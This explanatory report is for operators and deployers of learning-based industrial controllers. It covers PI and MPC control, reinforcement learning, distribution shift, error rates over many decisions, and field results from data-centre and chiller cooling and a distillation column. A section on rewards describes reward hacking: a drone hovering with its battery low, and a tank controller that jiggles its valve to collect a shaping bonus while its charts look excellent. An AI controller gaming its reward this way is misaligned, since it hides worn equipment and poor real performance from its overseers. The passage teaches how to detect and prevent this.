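# What operators must understand about the flexible behaviour of learning-based controllers

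## Controllers, operators and what it means for a controller to learn

A learning-based controller, or learned controller for short, controls a physical process using a rule derived from data or found through trial and reward. Conventional automation uses rules, formulas or models that engineers wrote and can read. The processes include chemical plants, power grids, cooling systems, aircraft and vehicles. An operator watches the process, sets its targets and intervenes when needed. A deployer is the organisation that puts the controller into service and is responsible for its use.

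For operators and deployers, flexible behaviour is what distinguishes learned controllers from other controllers. A learned controller can respond to the same reading with different actions, either because other circumstances differ or because the controller itself has changed since. This flexibility can make a process run better, but it can also leave the people in charge unable to predict what will happen next. Researchers and regulators disagree about what operators and deployers need to understand to get the benefit without being surprised.

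### The feedback loop

Nearly all automatic control uses a loop. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes this loop in its *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023), which covers systems that monitor or move physical equipment. A sensor measures a physical property. A controller computes a command from that measurement and a target, called the set point. An actuator, such as a valve or motor, carries out the command. This changes the process, and the sensor measures again.

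For example, a controller regulates the water level in a tank with a floor area of 2 m². The target level is 2.00 m, and the level must not pass 3.00 m. The controller can change only the inflow, while users downstream draw water as they need it. Each litre per second (0.001 m³/s) by which inflow exceeds outflow raises the level by 3 cm a minute. The tank holds 2 m³ of water between the target and the upper limit.

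The commonest rule for setting the inflow is proportional-integral (PI) control. It starts from the error *e*, which is the target minus the measured level:

inflow = Kp × e + Ki × ∫ e dt

Kp and Ki, the gains, are fixed numbers that an engineer chooses. At a level of 1.80 m, the error is 0.20 m. With Kp at 0.01 m³/s per metre, the proportional part adds 0.01 × 0.20 = 0.002 m³/s, or two litres per second. As the tank fills, the error and the proportional part both shrink.

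The proportional part alone leaves the level below the 2.00 m target. Suppose users draw a steady 0.003 m³/s. The proportional part supplies that much only when the error is 0.30 m, so the level settles at 1.70 m. The integral part, which adds up past error, removes this shortfall. Åström and Murray (2020) give the general argument in *Feedback Systems*. If the loop settles, the integral must have stopped growing, which happens only when the error is zero. In the tank, the integral part builds up until it supplies the whole 0.003 m³/s and the level is 2.00 m. The argument assumes only that a steady state exists, so it needs no model of the tank. It does not justify large gains, which make the level swing and can make the loop unstable.

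Adding a term that responds to the error's rate of change turns PI into PID control. Åström and Murray cite a 2002 survey of over eleven thousand controllers in refining, chemicals, and pulp and paper, in which 97% of the regulatory controllers used PID. In practice, controllers often lack the extra term. In a survey of more than 100 boiler-turbine units in Guangdong, 94.4% of the controllers were plain PI, 3.7% were full PID and 1.9% used advanced control.

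Even a PI controller can command different inflows for the same level reading. At 1.80 m, it commands more water after an hour of heavy draw than just after a restart, because its integral term has accumulated. An engineer with the two gains and a record of the level can calculate exactly why. Operators are therefore already used to varying output, but a learned controller is harder to understand because nobody may be able to do the equivalent calculation.

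Engineers supplement the control loop with safety interlocks, which are separate mechanisms that follow fixed rules. On the tank, a switch just below 3.00 m shuts the inlet valve whatever the controller commands. Chemical plants, refineries and nuclear sites use a formal version called a safety instrumented system, which brings the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a preset threshold. NIST notes that this system is often independent of the ordinary control system, so that a fault in the controller does not disable the protection, although some newer designs let the two communicate.

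Model predictive control (MPC) plans ahead. As Himmel, Matschek and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes*, describe it, the controller solves an optimisation problem over a limited stretch of the future, applies the first move, takes a new measurement and solves the problem again from there. For the tank, with one-minute steps, the model fits on a line:

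next level = level + 30 × (inflow − outflow)

The 30 is sixty seconds divided by 2 m². The MPC searches for the sequence of inflows over, say, the next twenty minutes that keeps the predicted level closest to 2.00 m without moving the valve too much, and it rejects any sequence that takes the level above 3.00 m. If the production schedule shows a heavy draw in ten minutes, the MPC can start filling the tank now. A PI controller cannot do this because it has no error to act on yet.

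An engineer who doubts the plan can open the model and check the 30 against the drawings. That check is much harder for a real plant. Himmel and colleagues point out that building a model from physical principles requires deep knowledge of the process, and that keeping a complex model up to date is often uneconomic. MPC also rarely works alone. In the layered arrangement they describe, an optimiser picks economically good operating points every few hours or days, an MPC steers the plant towards them, and PID controllers carry out the MPC's decisions within seconds.

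### What operators do

Operators work above these layers, using screens that show the process's current state and history. They have four tasks. They monitor the process, which for the tank means comparing the level, valve position and draw with what is normal for the hour. They set targets, perhaps raising the target level from 2.00 m to 2.30 m before a busy period. They diagnose abnormal readings. A level of 1.80 m with the inlet valve wide open could mean heavy demand, a leak, a blocked pipe or a faulty sensor, and each needs a different remedy. They also take over, switching the loop to manual and positioning the valve themselves. NIST recommends designing systems so that this can happen in stages, from full automation to an emergency mode in which operators do more, and then to no automation.

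All of this depends on a mental model, a person's working idea of what a system will do and why. A crude model, such as "the valve opens when the level is low", is enough for a PI loop. MPC requires a more detailed one because the valve may open while the level is exactly on target. An operator who does not know that the valve is opening ahead of a predicted draw could easily mistake good control for a fault.

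### How a controller learns

Supervised fitting starts from recorded examples, each paired with the output the controller should reproduce. For the tank, an engineer might collect a year of readings (level, draw, hour of the day) together with the inflow that an experienced operator or a well-built MPC chose each time. The engineer then picks a function with many adjustable numbers, often a neural network, and a training program adjusts them until the function's output is as close as possible to the recorded inflows. The engineer holds back some of the data to test the function on unseen cases. One reason to use this method is that a fitted function can replace a control law that takes too long to compute on small on-site hardware.

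Supervised fitting can also produce only the model inside an MPC and leave the planning unchanged. Himmel and colleagues treat this separately from learning the controller itself. The difference matters to an operator because, with a learned model, an engineer can still find the 3.00 m limit written down, although the predictions that the MPC checks against it now come from a fitted function.

Reinforcement learning does not need a record of right answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Process Control* (Spielberg, Tulsyan and colleagues, 2020), a primer for beginners, describes the cycle. At each time step, the controller receives the state of the process and picks an action. One step later, it receives the new state and a reward, a single number that scores what happened. The policy is the rule that leads from state to action, and training looks for the policy that yields the most reward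 over time.

An engineer has to write the reward. For the tank, it might be the negative of the squared error, with a small penalty for moving the valve and a penalty of 100 for passing 3.00 m. At 1.80 m, the squared error lowers the reward by 0.04. Anything the engineer cares about but leaves out of the reward has no influence on the policy.

Training usually maximises a total in which later rewards count for less. A reward one step ahead is multiplied by γ, a reward two steps ahead by γ², and so on, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that the designer chooses. Suppose the inflow exceeds the draw by 0.002 m³/s. From 2.00 m the tank reaches its limit after 1,000 seconds, which is 100 steps of ten seconds. When the controller makes its first wrong move, the penalty of 100 for that overflow counts as about 37 if γ is 0.99, but only about 0.003 if γ is 0.9, which does almost nothing to discourage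 the early steps towards the overflow.

Q-learning, a widely used method, improves the policy by estimating the total reward that follows each action in each state and correcting the estimate after every step. Suppose the estimate for opening the valve halfway at 1.80 m is −2.00. The step brings a reward of −0.04, and the best estimate from the new state is −1.50. With γ at 0.99, the updated target is −0.04 + 0.99 × (−1.50), or about −1.53. At a learning rate of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to −1.95. After many corrections, the policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Because levels and flows vary continuously, a table cannot hold all the estimates, so neural networks replace it. Spielberg and colleagues use two networks, one to pick the action and one to estimate that action's value.

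Training usually begins in a simulator, because a controller that starts by trying almost any action would overflow a real tank many times. Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, describe a two-stage method for bioprocesses. The policy first trains at length on an approximate model, then adapts through further training on the true process. They report that this method outperformed an MPC because it handled uncertainty and model errors better.

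An MPC does its heavy computing while the plant runs, using a model that an engineer can inspect, whereas reinforcement learning does most of its computing beforehand and produces a network of numerical weights. Bloor and colleagues also caution that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself provide zero steady-state error or a guarantee of stability, both of which process engineers expect. Åström and Murray's proof for integral action has no counterpart in reinforcement learning unless someone designs the controller to provide one.

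Many researchers therefore keep the conventional controller and let learning adjust it. Some of the work that Bloor and colleagues survey uses reinforcement learning to tune PID gains, and some uses it to set schedules for a lower-level MPC. In *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, 2026), a learning agent found good parameters on a simulated industrial benchmark and passed them to a simple PID controller. Gu reports that, in simulation, this controller matched the best agent's performance and kept the reliability of a classical controller. In designs like these, an operator may see an ordinary PID loop whose gains or target nobody chose by hand.

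### Frozen or adaptive, active or advisory

A frozen controller stops learning before it is put to use, while an adaptive one keeps learning as it runs. Spielberg and colleagues propose an adaptive controller that learns its policy in real time from the process, and they demonstrate it in simulation. They want to reduce maintenance, because processes change and rebuilding the model behind a conventional advanced controller can take two weeks or more. A third kind of controller, common in plants that make their product in batches, stays fixed during each batch and learns between batches. To the operator on shift it behaves like a frozen controller, but what the operator learned about it last month may no longer hold.

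A frozen policy can still respond flexibly. If its inputs include the draw and the hour as well as the level, it can command quite different inflows at 1.80 m. A deterministic policy will command the same inflow whenever all its inputs repeat. Some policies are stochastic, meaning that they assign a probability to each action and choose at random according to those probabilities.

Controllers also differ in who acts. In active control the system moves the valve itself, while in advisory control it recommends an inflow and a person decides whether to apply it. Either kind can be frozen or adaptive. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner bodies advise owners of critical infrastructure to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, and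 to make sure that any process using AI can revert to traditional automation or manual operation.

Large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, mostly operate further from the physical equipment. CISA places predictive machine learning at the levels of a plant that run from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and LLMs typically in the business networks above, where they may work on exported data. It notes that engineers usually build randomness into an LLM's output, so the same question can get different answers, and it says that LLMs "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these settings. An LLM agent, software that uses an LLM to take actions, can still do engineering work that supports the control loop. *A Physics-Informed Framework for PID Tuning of Chemical Processes* (2026) uses LLM agents to tune PID controllers. Once the agents have finished,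 a PID formula runs the process, with gains that an engineer can read and overrule.

### Four views on what people need to know

One view is that operators should learn how machine learning works in general, because its errors look nonsensical to people but are predictable from its probabilistic nature, as Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI*. Another is that general theory helps little at the control desk, and operators should practise with the particular controller they will supervise until they know how it tends to behave. A third is that safety should come from engineered limits, such as interlocks and checks that block dangerous commands, so that it depends as little as possible on anyone's understanding of the policy. The most restrictive view is that the learned controller should only give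 advice and a person should take every action.

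## How a learned controller behaves differently from conventional automation

### What "probabilistic" means

The word "probabilistic", often applied to learned controllers, can describe how a controller picks its actions, what people know about its reliability, or a forecast about a single case. An operator who confuses these meanings will look for problems in the wrong place.

At a level of 1.80 m, a stochastic policy for the tank might open the valve halfway nine times in ten and three quarters of the way one time in ten. Designers want this randomness during training because a controller has to vary its actions to find better ones. For use in the plant, they can switch it off by having the controller always take the most probable action. A frozen policy run this way always gives the same output for the same input.

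A learned controller's reliability is known only statistically, because nobody can work out from a network's weights how often it will be wrong. As Stadelmann and colleagues explain, developers count the errors on held-back test data and assume that future inputs will resemble it. A score of 99.9% therefore describes a collection of cases and does not mean that the controller has a 0.1% chance of error at 1.80 m tonight. A deterministic policy is either right or wrong for that exact set of inputs, and the result will be the same every time they recur.

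A learned function can also attach a probability to one case, such as a 70% chance that a heavy draw will start within ten minutes. That number is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that a heavy draw follows about seven in ten such forecasts. The probabilities in a stochastic policy can't replace such a forecast, because they only set how often the policy chooses each action. A policy that gives 90% to the half-open valve will choose it nine times in ten, whether or not it is the right choice.

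### Many inputs, one command

The PI rule for the tank uses one reading and its history, whereas a learned policy can use everything the plant measures. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (Lademann, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) analyses a learned controller in the heating network of a research factory in Darmstadt. The network has two combined heat and power units, a gas boiler and heat storage. Every three minutes, the policy chose settings using the storage temperatures, the heat demand, the factory's other electricity use, energy prices, the production mode and how long each power unit had been running. A change in the electricity price could alter its choice even if every temperature on the operator's screen stayed the same.

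Some policies also have a memory. Buildings store heat that no sensor measures, so the effect of an action is delayed, and *ADAPT* (2026) gives this as a reason heating and cooling are hard for reinforcement learning. For this task, Boitel and Zhang (2026), in *Generalizing HVAC Control With Domain Randomized Reinforcement Learning*, use a recurrent policy, a network that carries information from one step to the next. Even with frozen weights, such a network can respond differently to the same readings depending on what came before. The integral term also makes a PI loop's output depend on past readings, but it is a single number with a plain meaning.

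An operator cannot at first tell from the screen whether the controller is preparing for demand or responding to a failing sensor. Suppose that at 05:40 the tank is at its 2.00 m target and the inflow matches the three litres per second that users draw. The controller then raises the inflow to four litres per second. It may be filling the tank early because the hour and the production schedule suggest a heavy draw at 06:00. Or the level sensor may be failing. If its reading drifts down by 3 cm a minute, the controller has to add a litre per second just to hold the reading at 2.00 m.

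The flow meters help to separate them. Ürkmez, Kallesøe and colleagues (2025), in *A Robust Predictive Control Method for Pump Scheduling in Water Distribution Networks*, start from the balance that governs any water tank:

floor area × rate of change of level = inflow − outflow

If the floor area is 2 m² and inflow exceeds outflow by one litre per second, the level must rise by 3 cm a minute, regardless of why the controller is filling. The table shows the readings ten minutes later and adds a third possibility, an unmetered leak of one litre per second.

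| Reading at 05:50 | Early filling | Slipping sensor | Unmetered leak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflow and metered draw (litres per second) | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 | 4 and 3 |
| Level on the screen | 2.30 m | 2.00 m | 2.00 m |
| Level calculated from the flow meters | 2.30 m | 2.30 m | 2.30 m |
| Level on a second, independent gauge | 2.30 m | 2.30 m | 2.00 m |
| Heavy draw on the production schedule | yes | no | no |

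If the level on the screen differs from the calculated level, something is wrong. Operators need the second gauge to tell whether the fault is in the sensor or the pipework. The schedule is weaker evidence, since a sensor can also fail just before a busy hour. If the sensor is slipping and nobody checks, the water reaches the high-level switch in a little over half an hour while the screen still shows 2.00 m.

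The balance check cannot detect a constant sensor error. If a sensor has read 20 cm low since installation, its reading still rises and falls at the correct rate, so only the second gauge reveals the error. No instrument check can detect a wrong forecast, because the gauges still agree when the controller fills the tank for a heavy draw that never comes.

Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos (2025), in *On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents*, measured how much bad inputs can change a learned controller's actions. Their agent manages congestion on a small simulated power grid in five-minute steps. They corrupted only the measurements that reached the agent, not the grid itself. With a 20% chance of a new random fault at each step, the agent changed its action about 6 times in 1,000 steps, or roughly twice a day. With a new fault at every step, it changed its action about 34 times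 in 1,000 steps, or roughly ten times a day. The new actions had almost nothing in common with the originals, scoring about 0.005 on a scale where identical actions score 1.

Under random faults, the agent generally kept more than 90% of its normal reward and ran for more than 90% of its normal time before a grid failure, except at the highest fault rate. It took more actions to do so. When Tjhay and colleagues trained a second agent to find the most damaging moments and readings to corrupt, reward and running time both fell below 30% of normal. A controller that performs well under random faults can therefore still have serious weak spots.

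### Strategies nobody wrote, and rewards taken literally

In the Darmstadt factory, the policy's strategy was very different from the existing rules. It kept the heat storage always active, switched it often between charging and discharging, and left the second power unit off. Lademann and colleagues saw a benefit in the constant switching, which made temperatures in the network steadier. They could also explain why the policy failed to exploit changes in the electricity price. It received no forecasts, the reward may have given long-term cost too little weight, and the discount factor undervalued later savings. To explain this, they had to know how the engineers had set up the training. An operator who only sees the second unit standing idle could reasonably suspect a breakdown.

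An unfamiliar strategy may still be a good one. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of learning systems that surprised the people who built or studied them. In one, AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, placed a stone on the fifth line, although players learn to make that kind of move only on the third or fourth. David Silver, one of its developers, recalls that players thought AlphaGo's operator might have made a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game. Because the collection deliberately includes only surprises, most of them from games and research, it doesn't measure how often a plant controller would produce one.

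A learned controller can also surprise operators because training increases the reward, a score defined by the engineer that may not measure what the engineer wanted. *Reinforcement Learning in High-Energy Physics* (2026), a survey that covers the control of particle accelerators, calls the reward the most critical and most difficult design choice. A badly specified reward leads to reward hacking, in which the controller satisfies the letter of the objective but violates its intent. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns reward for covering users on the ground and hovers close to them while its battery runs dangerously low.

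The same thing can happen with the tank. Suppose that, to speed up training, an engineer adds a bonus of 1 for every ten-second step that brings the level closer to 2.00 m. The controller can set the inflow one litre per second below the draw for one step, which lowers the level by half a centimetre, and then one litre per second above the draw for the next, which returns it to 2.00 m and earns the bonus. A controller that repeats this all day collects 180 points an hour, while one that keeps the level constant collects none. The squared error never exceeds 0.000025, so every chart of the level looks excellent while the valve wears out from moving every ten seconds.

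The high-energy physics survey gives a form of bonus that avoids this. Let Φ(s) be a score for how good a state is, s the state before a step and s′ the state after it. The new reward is then:

r′ = r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

If Φ is minus the distance from the target in metres, and γ is close to 1, moving half a centimetre back towards the target adds 0.005 to the reward and moving half a centimetre away subtracts 0.005, so the controller no longer gains by bobbing. A bonus of this form does not change which policy is best under the original reward, so it cannot correct an original reward that was wrong.

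A learned controller can also respect a written limit while giving up most of the margin that protected the equipment under conventional control. The maker of the factory's combined heat and power units specifies an average run of at least three hours, and longer runs mean less wear. In simulation, runs averaged 15.6 hours under the conventional rules and 4.4 hours under the learned policy.

How a limit enters the training matters too. An MPC rejects any plan predicted to take the tank above 3.00 m, but a penalty only reduces a learned controller's reward when the level exceeds that limit. Su, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning Methods for Modern Power Systems*, put penalties among the methods that encourage a policy to stay within limits but cannot guarantee it. Some other methods enforce a limit only on average, so a tank whose level averages 2.00 m over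 a week may still have overflowed twice. Pan, Petsagkourakis and colleagues (2020), in *Constrained Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Process Optimization*, consider enforcement on average insufficient for chemical and biochemical plants.

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends recording the plant's real performance separately from the reward. If the reward is high while the plant runs badly, the reward is measuring the wrong thing. In Darmstadt, both performance and reward got worse when the learned policy moved from simulation to the real network. Over 90 simulated days, the policy ran the network for 7.2 cents per kilowatt-hour, against 8.8 for the rule-based controller, and earned more reward. Over three days on the real network, it ran the network for 8.6 cents against 8.3, fell short of the target temperature by 3.5 °C against 1.1 °C, and earned less reward. This points more to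 a mismatch between simulator and plant than to a loophole in the reward, although the test was short and the two controllers started from different conditions.

### Inside and outside the training data

A learned function is most reliable near the cases it was fitted to. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate this with a curve fitted through eleven points from the parabola y = x². The curve follows the parabola where the points are close together. In a wide gap between points, no data constrain the curve, and a flexible function such as a deep neural network could swing wildly. It still returns a value there, with no indication that the value may be unreliable.

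Suppose the tank's learned policy was trained on draws of up to five litres per second, and the fire brigade opens a hydrant and takes twelve. The PI rule still applies the same formula, so an engineer can calculate what it will do. The learned policy also commands an inflow, but no training case shows whether that inflow is right for such a large draw.

Q-learning can make this worse because the policy takes the action with the highest estimated value, so the errors that affect the plant are mostly overestimates. Suppose the tank level is 2.60 m, which rarely occurred in training. The estimate for closing the valve is −3, which is about right. The estimate for opening it fully is −1, which is too high because of a bad extrapolation, so the policy opens the valve. If the error had instead made opening look worse than it is, the policy would have closed the valve and nobody would have noticed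 the error.

*Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Wang and Dong, 2025) describes a test of a learned controller in a student office in Syracuse, New York. One version was trained on about a month of data from January and February. On 11 March, the weather was much warmer than anything in its training data. That afternoon, the room temperature rose above the setpoint, and the controller shut off the cooling.

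Nothing in that command marked it as a guess. A valve position or a cooling setting comes with no indication of confidence unless the designers add a separate check for unfamiliar inputs. Stadelmann and colleagues illustrate confident error with a language model that answers a simple riddle wrongly and then justifies its answer. A controller's error can be harder to spot because the output is an ordinary-looking number with no justification to examine.

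A model can have high average accuracy and still have this problem. Jiang and colleagues also tested a standard neural network that predicts room temperature, and its predictions matched the measurements. But when they varied the equipment's input from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling, the predicted temperature did not change. A controller trained on such a model has no incentive to cool the room, because cooling uses energy and appears to have no effect on temperature. A test of prediction error alone would not have revealed this fault.

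Learned controllers can also work well in conditions that were not part of their training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Heat Pump and Underfloor Heating Control* (2026) tested a controller on simulated buildings with worse insulation than in its training, and comfort violations typically stayed around 0.1 °C. Boitel and Zhang vary the simulated building during training so that a new, real building is more likely to resemble one the controller has been trained on. Operators cannot tell from the commands whether the controller is coping with new conditions, because the commands look the same either way.

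### Shift, drift and retraining

The warm March day is a case of distribution shift, in which conditions in use differ from those in training. An earlier case occurred in the Syracuse office. The students moved out after April 2024, and from January 2025 heat lamps replaced the heat that people and their activity had added to the room. The controller's model, built from data recorded before mid-January 2025, still reflected the old heat source and overestimated the room temperature, so on 11 February the system kept cooling although the room had not reached its upper limit.

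Changes of season or building can have the same effect. *ADAPT* reports that recent surveys describe learned heating and cooling control as brittle under both kinds of change. The paper's own method held up better than competing methods when moved between summer and winter and between Stockholm and Arizona, so brittleness varies with the controller's design.

Drift is a slower change in which the process or its data move away from the training conditions and accuracy declines. Lademann and colleagues note that equipment in a plant like the one in Darmstadt loses efficiency with age. Adapting the controller may require revising the simulator, retraining the policy and searching again for good training settings. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026) warns that reported energy savings of 25–50% may be too optimistic if controllers drift, equipment degrades or people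 use the building differently over the years.

Drift affects a PI loop and a frozen policy differently. Suppose limescale narrows the tank's inlet until it delivers 20% less than the controller commands. To match a draw of 0.003 m³/s, the controller must command 0.00375 m³/s. The PI loop's integral term makes up the difference, and the level returns to 2.00 m. Suppose instead that a frozen policy learned, with a clean inlet, to command the draw plus 0.01 m³/s for each metre of error. It reaches 0.00375 m³/s only when the error is 0.075 m, so the level settles at about 1.93 m. As the scale thickens, the level sinks further. No alarm sounds, because 1.93 m is an ordinary level. An MPC that still uses the old model can have a similar shortfall unless its designers have added a correction.

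The usual remedy is to retrain, but this can introduce new faults. After the trouble in February, Jiang and colleagues retrained both the building model and the controller on data from after 15 January. This fixed the mismatch with the heat lamps, but the new controller failed on the warm day in March. They then retrained the controller on the whole historical record, and it held the room close to its upper temperature limit, as they wanted. The office had in effect used three different controllers, and experience with one was a poor guide to how the next would behave.

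*Interpretable Control by Reinforcement Learning* (Hein, Limmer and Runkler, 2020) explains how a correction for one situation can disturb the controller's behaviour in another. The network uses the same weights for every situation, so adjusting them to fit one new experience also shifts its estimates for unrelated situations, in ways nobody can predict. A known countermeasure is to train on all the earlier experience along with the new, much as the Syracuse team eventually did. Retuning a PI loop also affects every level, but predictably; doubling Kp, for example, doubles the proportional response everywhere.

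An adaptive controller makes such changes while it runs, so there is no new version to announce. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* (2025) describes one that heated a real home and adjusted its strategy to the house within one or two days. Some of the numbers in its model drifted to impossible values, including a negative coefficient for solar heating, which would mean that sunshine cooled the house. The controller still saved energy, because its designers had built the model around simple thermal equations that kept its behaviour within bounds. A deployer who looked only at the energy bill would not have known that part of the model was wrong.

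Controllers that keep learning after deployment remain unusual. Stadelmann and colleagues observe that developers fix the parameters of the vast majority of machine-learning systems before deployment. For most operators, then, a change in the controller's behaviour will come from a changed process, a changed input or a new version that somebody chose to install.

### Errors over a day of decisions

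A controller that acts every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. Suppose tests show that 99.9% of its decisions are acceptable. If errors are independent, the chance of a day without a bad decision is 0.999^288, or about 75%, so the chance of at least one is about 25% a day and about 87% a week. Stadelmann and colleagues make the same calculation for a visual inspection system that is right on 95% of images and needs up to 30 images per item. It would misjudge at least one image on 78.5% of the items that need all 30.

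To bring the daily chance down to 1%, the controller would need to be right about 99.9965% of the time, an error rate of 0.0035%. If a test of *n* independent decisions contains no errors, a statistical rule of thumb puts the error rate below 3/*n* with 95% confidence. By this rule, showing that the error rate is below 0.1% takes 3,000 decisions without an error, or about ten days of operation, while showing that it is below 0.0035% takes about 86,000, or about ten months.

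In control, however, errors are rarely independent. The tank's level, the draw and the weather change little in five minutes, so a policy that is wrong now will probably be wrong at the next step. Sensor faults also tend to persist; Tjhay and colleagues assume in their simulation that they last 30 minutes on average. A wrong action can also push the process into a state that the policy has seldom met, where the next action is more likely to be wrong. A distribution shift can last for weeks. In the grid simulation, declines in reward took an average of 420 to 480 steps, or about a day and a half, to reach their lowest point.

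Clustering makes trouble rarer but much worse. If errors arrive in hour-long runs of twelve at the same average error rate, a run starts about once every six weeks, and the chance of trouble on a given day falls from 25% to about 2.4%. One wrong decision that overfeeds the tank by two litres per second raises the level by 30 cm before the next decision can correct it. If the controller repeats that error without a break, the level rises from 2.00 m to 3.00 m in under 17 minutes, before the fourth decision ends.

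A deployer therefore needs to know how long periods of bad decisions last as well as how often decisions are wrong. Pan and colleagues require that the probability of staying within every limit throughout a complete run of the process be at least 1 − ω, where ω is a small risk that someone has chosen to accept. They estimate this probability by simulating whole runs, so they do not have to assume that errors are independent, but they do assume that the simulator resembles the plant. Su and colleagues caution that differences between the two can cause a controller to break limits in practice that it meets in theory.

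### Where the contrast is weaker

MPC also plans ahead, so it can puzzle an operator in the same way. The MPC that Ürkmez and colleagues designed for the water network of Randers, a town in Denmark, schedules pumps using tank levels, demand forecasts and electricity prices, while keeping each tank between its limits. Its designers even fitted the constants in its model to simulated data. They set its margins for error from simulations and past demand, so its guarantees also depend on the future resembling the past. Unlike a learned controller, it uses a linear model, and an engineer can read its limits and the cost it minimises.

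When a learned controller outperforms simple rules, the gain may owe as much to planning ahead as to learning. In the simulated water network of *Gym4ReaL* (2025), a learned pump controller outperformed the default rules, which respond only to the current tank level. The test did not include a model predictive controller (MPC), which also plans ahead. In Boitel and Zhang's comparison, which did include one, the learned controller beat a PID controller and approached the performance of a well-tuned MPC without surpassing it. MPC also shares some of the weaknesses of learned control. *Comparative Field Deployment of Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control* notes that both MPC and model-based reinforcement learning can struggle in conditions beyond their data.

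Large rule-based systems also surprise people. Ten on-off conditions can combine in 1,024 ways, and no operator has seen them all. Suppose one rule starts the tank's pump when the level is low, and another prevents a restart within ten minutes of a stop to protect the motor. If the pump trips just as demand peaks, the level falls while the pump is stopped, even though both rules are working as written. Pilots have long had similar trouble with autopilots that switch between modes. An engineer can later trace such an event to the rule responsible if the rules are available, but Lademann and colleagues report that equipment manufacturers frequently do not supply the details of their local control logic.

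A learned controller can be readable. Hein and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find short equations and if-then rules for balancing a pole on a moving cart. One equation, derived only from data recorded while people tried to balance the pole by hand, balanced a physical pole on the first attempt. An engineer can read such a controller much like a PI formula. However, balancing a pole involves only a few measurements, and plants normally have many inputs. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that one of their methods tends to produce unreadable rules when there are many inputs.

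## What learned controllers have done in service

Three installations show what gains learned controllers have produced in service, and under what restrictions. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes how Google put a learned controller in direct charge of cooling at several data centres. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes tests of a similar controller at a university and in a commercial building, carried out with Trane, a supplier of building-management systems. In Japan, the automation company Yokogawa and the chemical company JSR used reinforcement learning to control a distillation column, which separates liquids by their boiling points. Yokogawa (2022) reported on the first 35 days.

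All the results in the table are the developers' or the vendor's own figures.

| | Google data centres | University and commercial building | Distillation column |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the controller could change | Cooling equipment such as fans | Twelve settings of the plant that chills the water | Two valves |
| How often it acted | Every five minutes | Every five minutes | Not given |
| Baseline | The same data centres before AI control | Trane's rules, on alternate days | Operators setting the valves by hand |
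| Reported result | About 30% less electricity per unit of cooling | 9% and 13% less energy | 40% less steam |
| Running time reported | Nine months | Three months at each site | 35 days, then almost a year |
| What took over | On-site rules | Trane's rules | Normal plant control |

The percentages can't be ranked because their baselines are so different. Beating a tuned set of rules in the same week's weather is harder than beating last year's average.

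### Google's data centres

The controller grew out of a 2016 advisory system in which neural networks recommended cooling settings and data-centre managers decided whether to apply them. MIT Technology Review's *Google just gave control over data center cooling to an AI* (2018) reported savings of around 40% in those cooling systems. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) says critics have faulted a 40% claim from that period for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Operators told the developers that carrying out the recommendations took too much effort and supervision, and asked whether the system could save as much without the manual work.

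In the version with direct control, neural networks use readings from thousands of sensors to predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The software discards options that break a limit or whose predicted effects are too uncertain, and the data centre's own control system checks the chosen option again. Operators can leave AI control at any time. Google kept the controller within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings in exchange for safety.

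The improvement rose from 12% at launch to about 30% nine months later. Gamble and Gao plausibly attribute this rise to the growing amount of training data, but a comparison with past performance cannot separate the controller's contribution from the effects of changes in weather, computing load or equipment.

Some of the gain came from strategies operators had not been using. From the advisory version, they learned to spread the cooling load across more equipment rather than less. Under direct control, the system used winter conditions to make the water colder than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling. Dan Fuenffinger, an operator who had worked closely with it, said this was "amazing to see".

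Sources disagree on whether Google's system counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) leaves it out unless a public primary source shows that it was more than predictive control. Luo and colleagues, many of whom worked at Google or its AI company DeepMind, describe their own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The label matters little to an operator, because in either case networks fitted to data estimate the effect of each action.

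### Two commercial cooling plants

The university plant cooled several campus buildings. The other site combined a shopping centre, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Both were harder to control than a data centre because demand for cooling changes with the number of people inside and the controller had to coordinate several chillers, the machines that cool the water.

Luo and colleagues alternated daily between the learned controller and Trane's rules. They discarded the two hours after each changeover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling loads. Engineers had tuned the rules before the tests, so the baseline was probably better than the average plant's. These tests provide much stronger evidence than a before-and-after comparison, but they were two field experiments, as the economics survey says, and not a broad, lasting rollout.

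The savings were largest in cool weather and at low load. In hot weather with high load, the equipment ran near its maximum capacity, so the controller had fewer choices. It still outperformed the rules, but a deployer can expect smaller savings than average on the hottest days.

#### How the controller chose

Every five minutes, the software generated up to 100,000 permitted combinations of settings. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, predicted the energy use of each combination and its effect on 24 limits, such as water temperatures. The software removed combinations likely to break a limit. It then usually chose the one with the lowest value of:

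predicted energy use + disagreement between the networks

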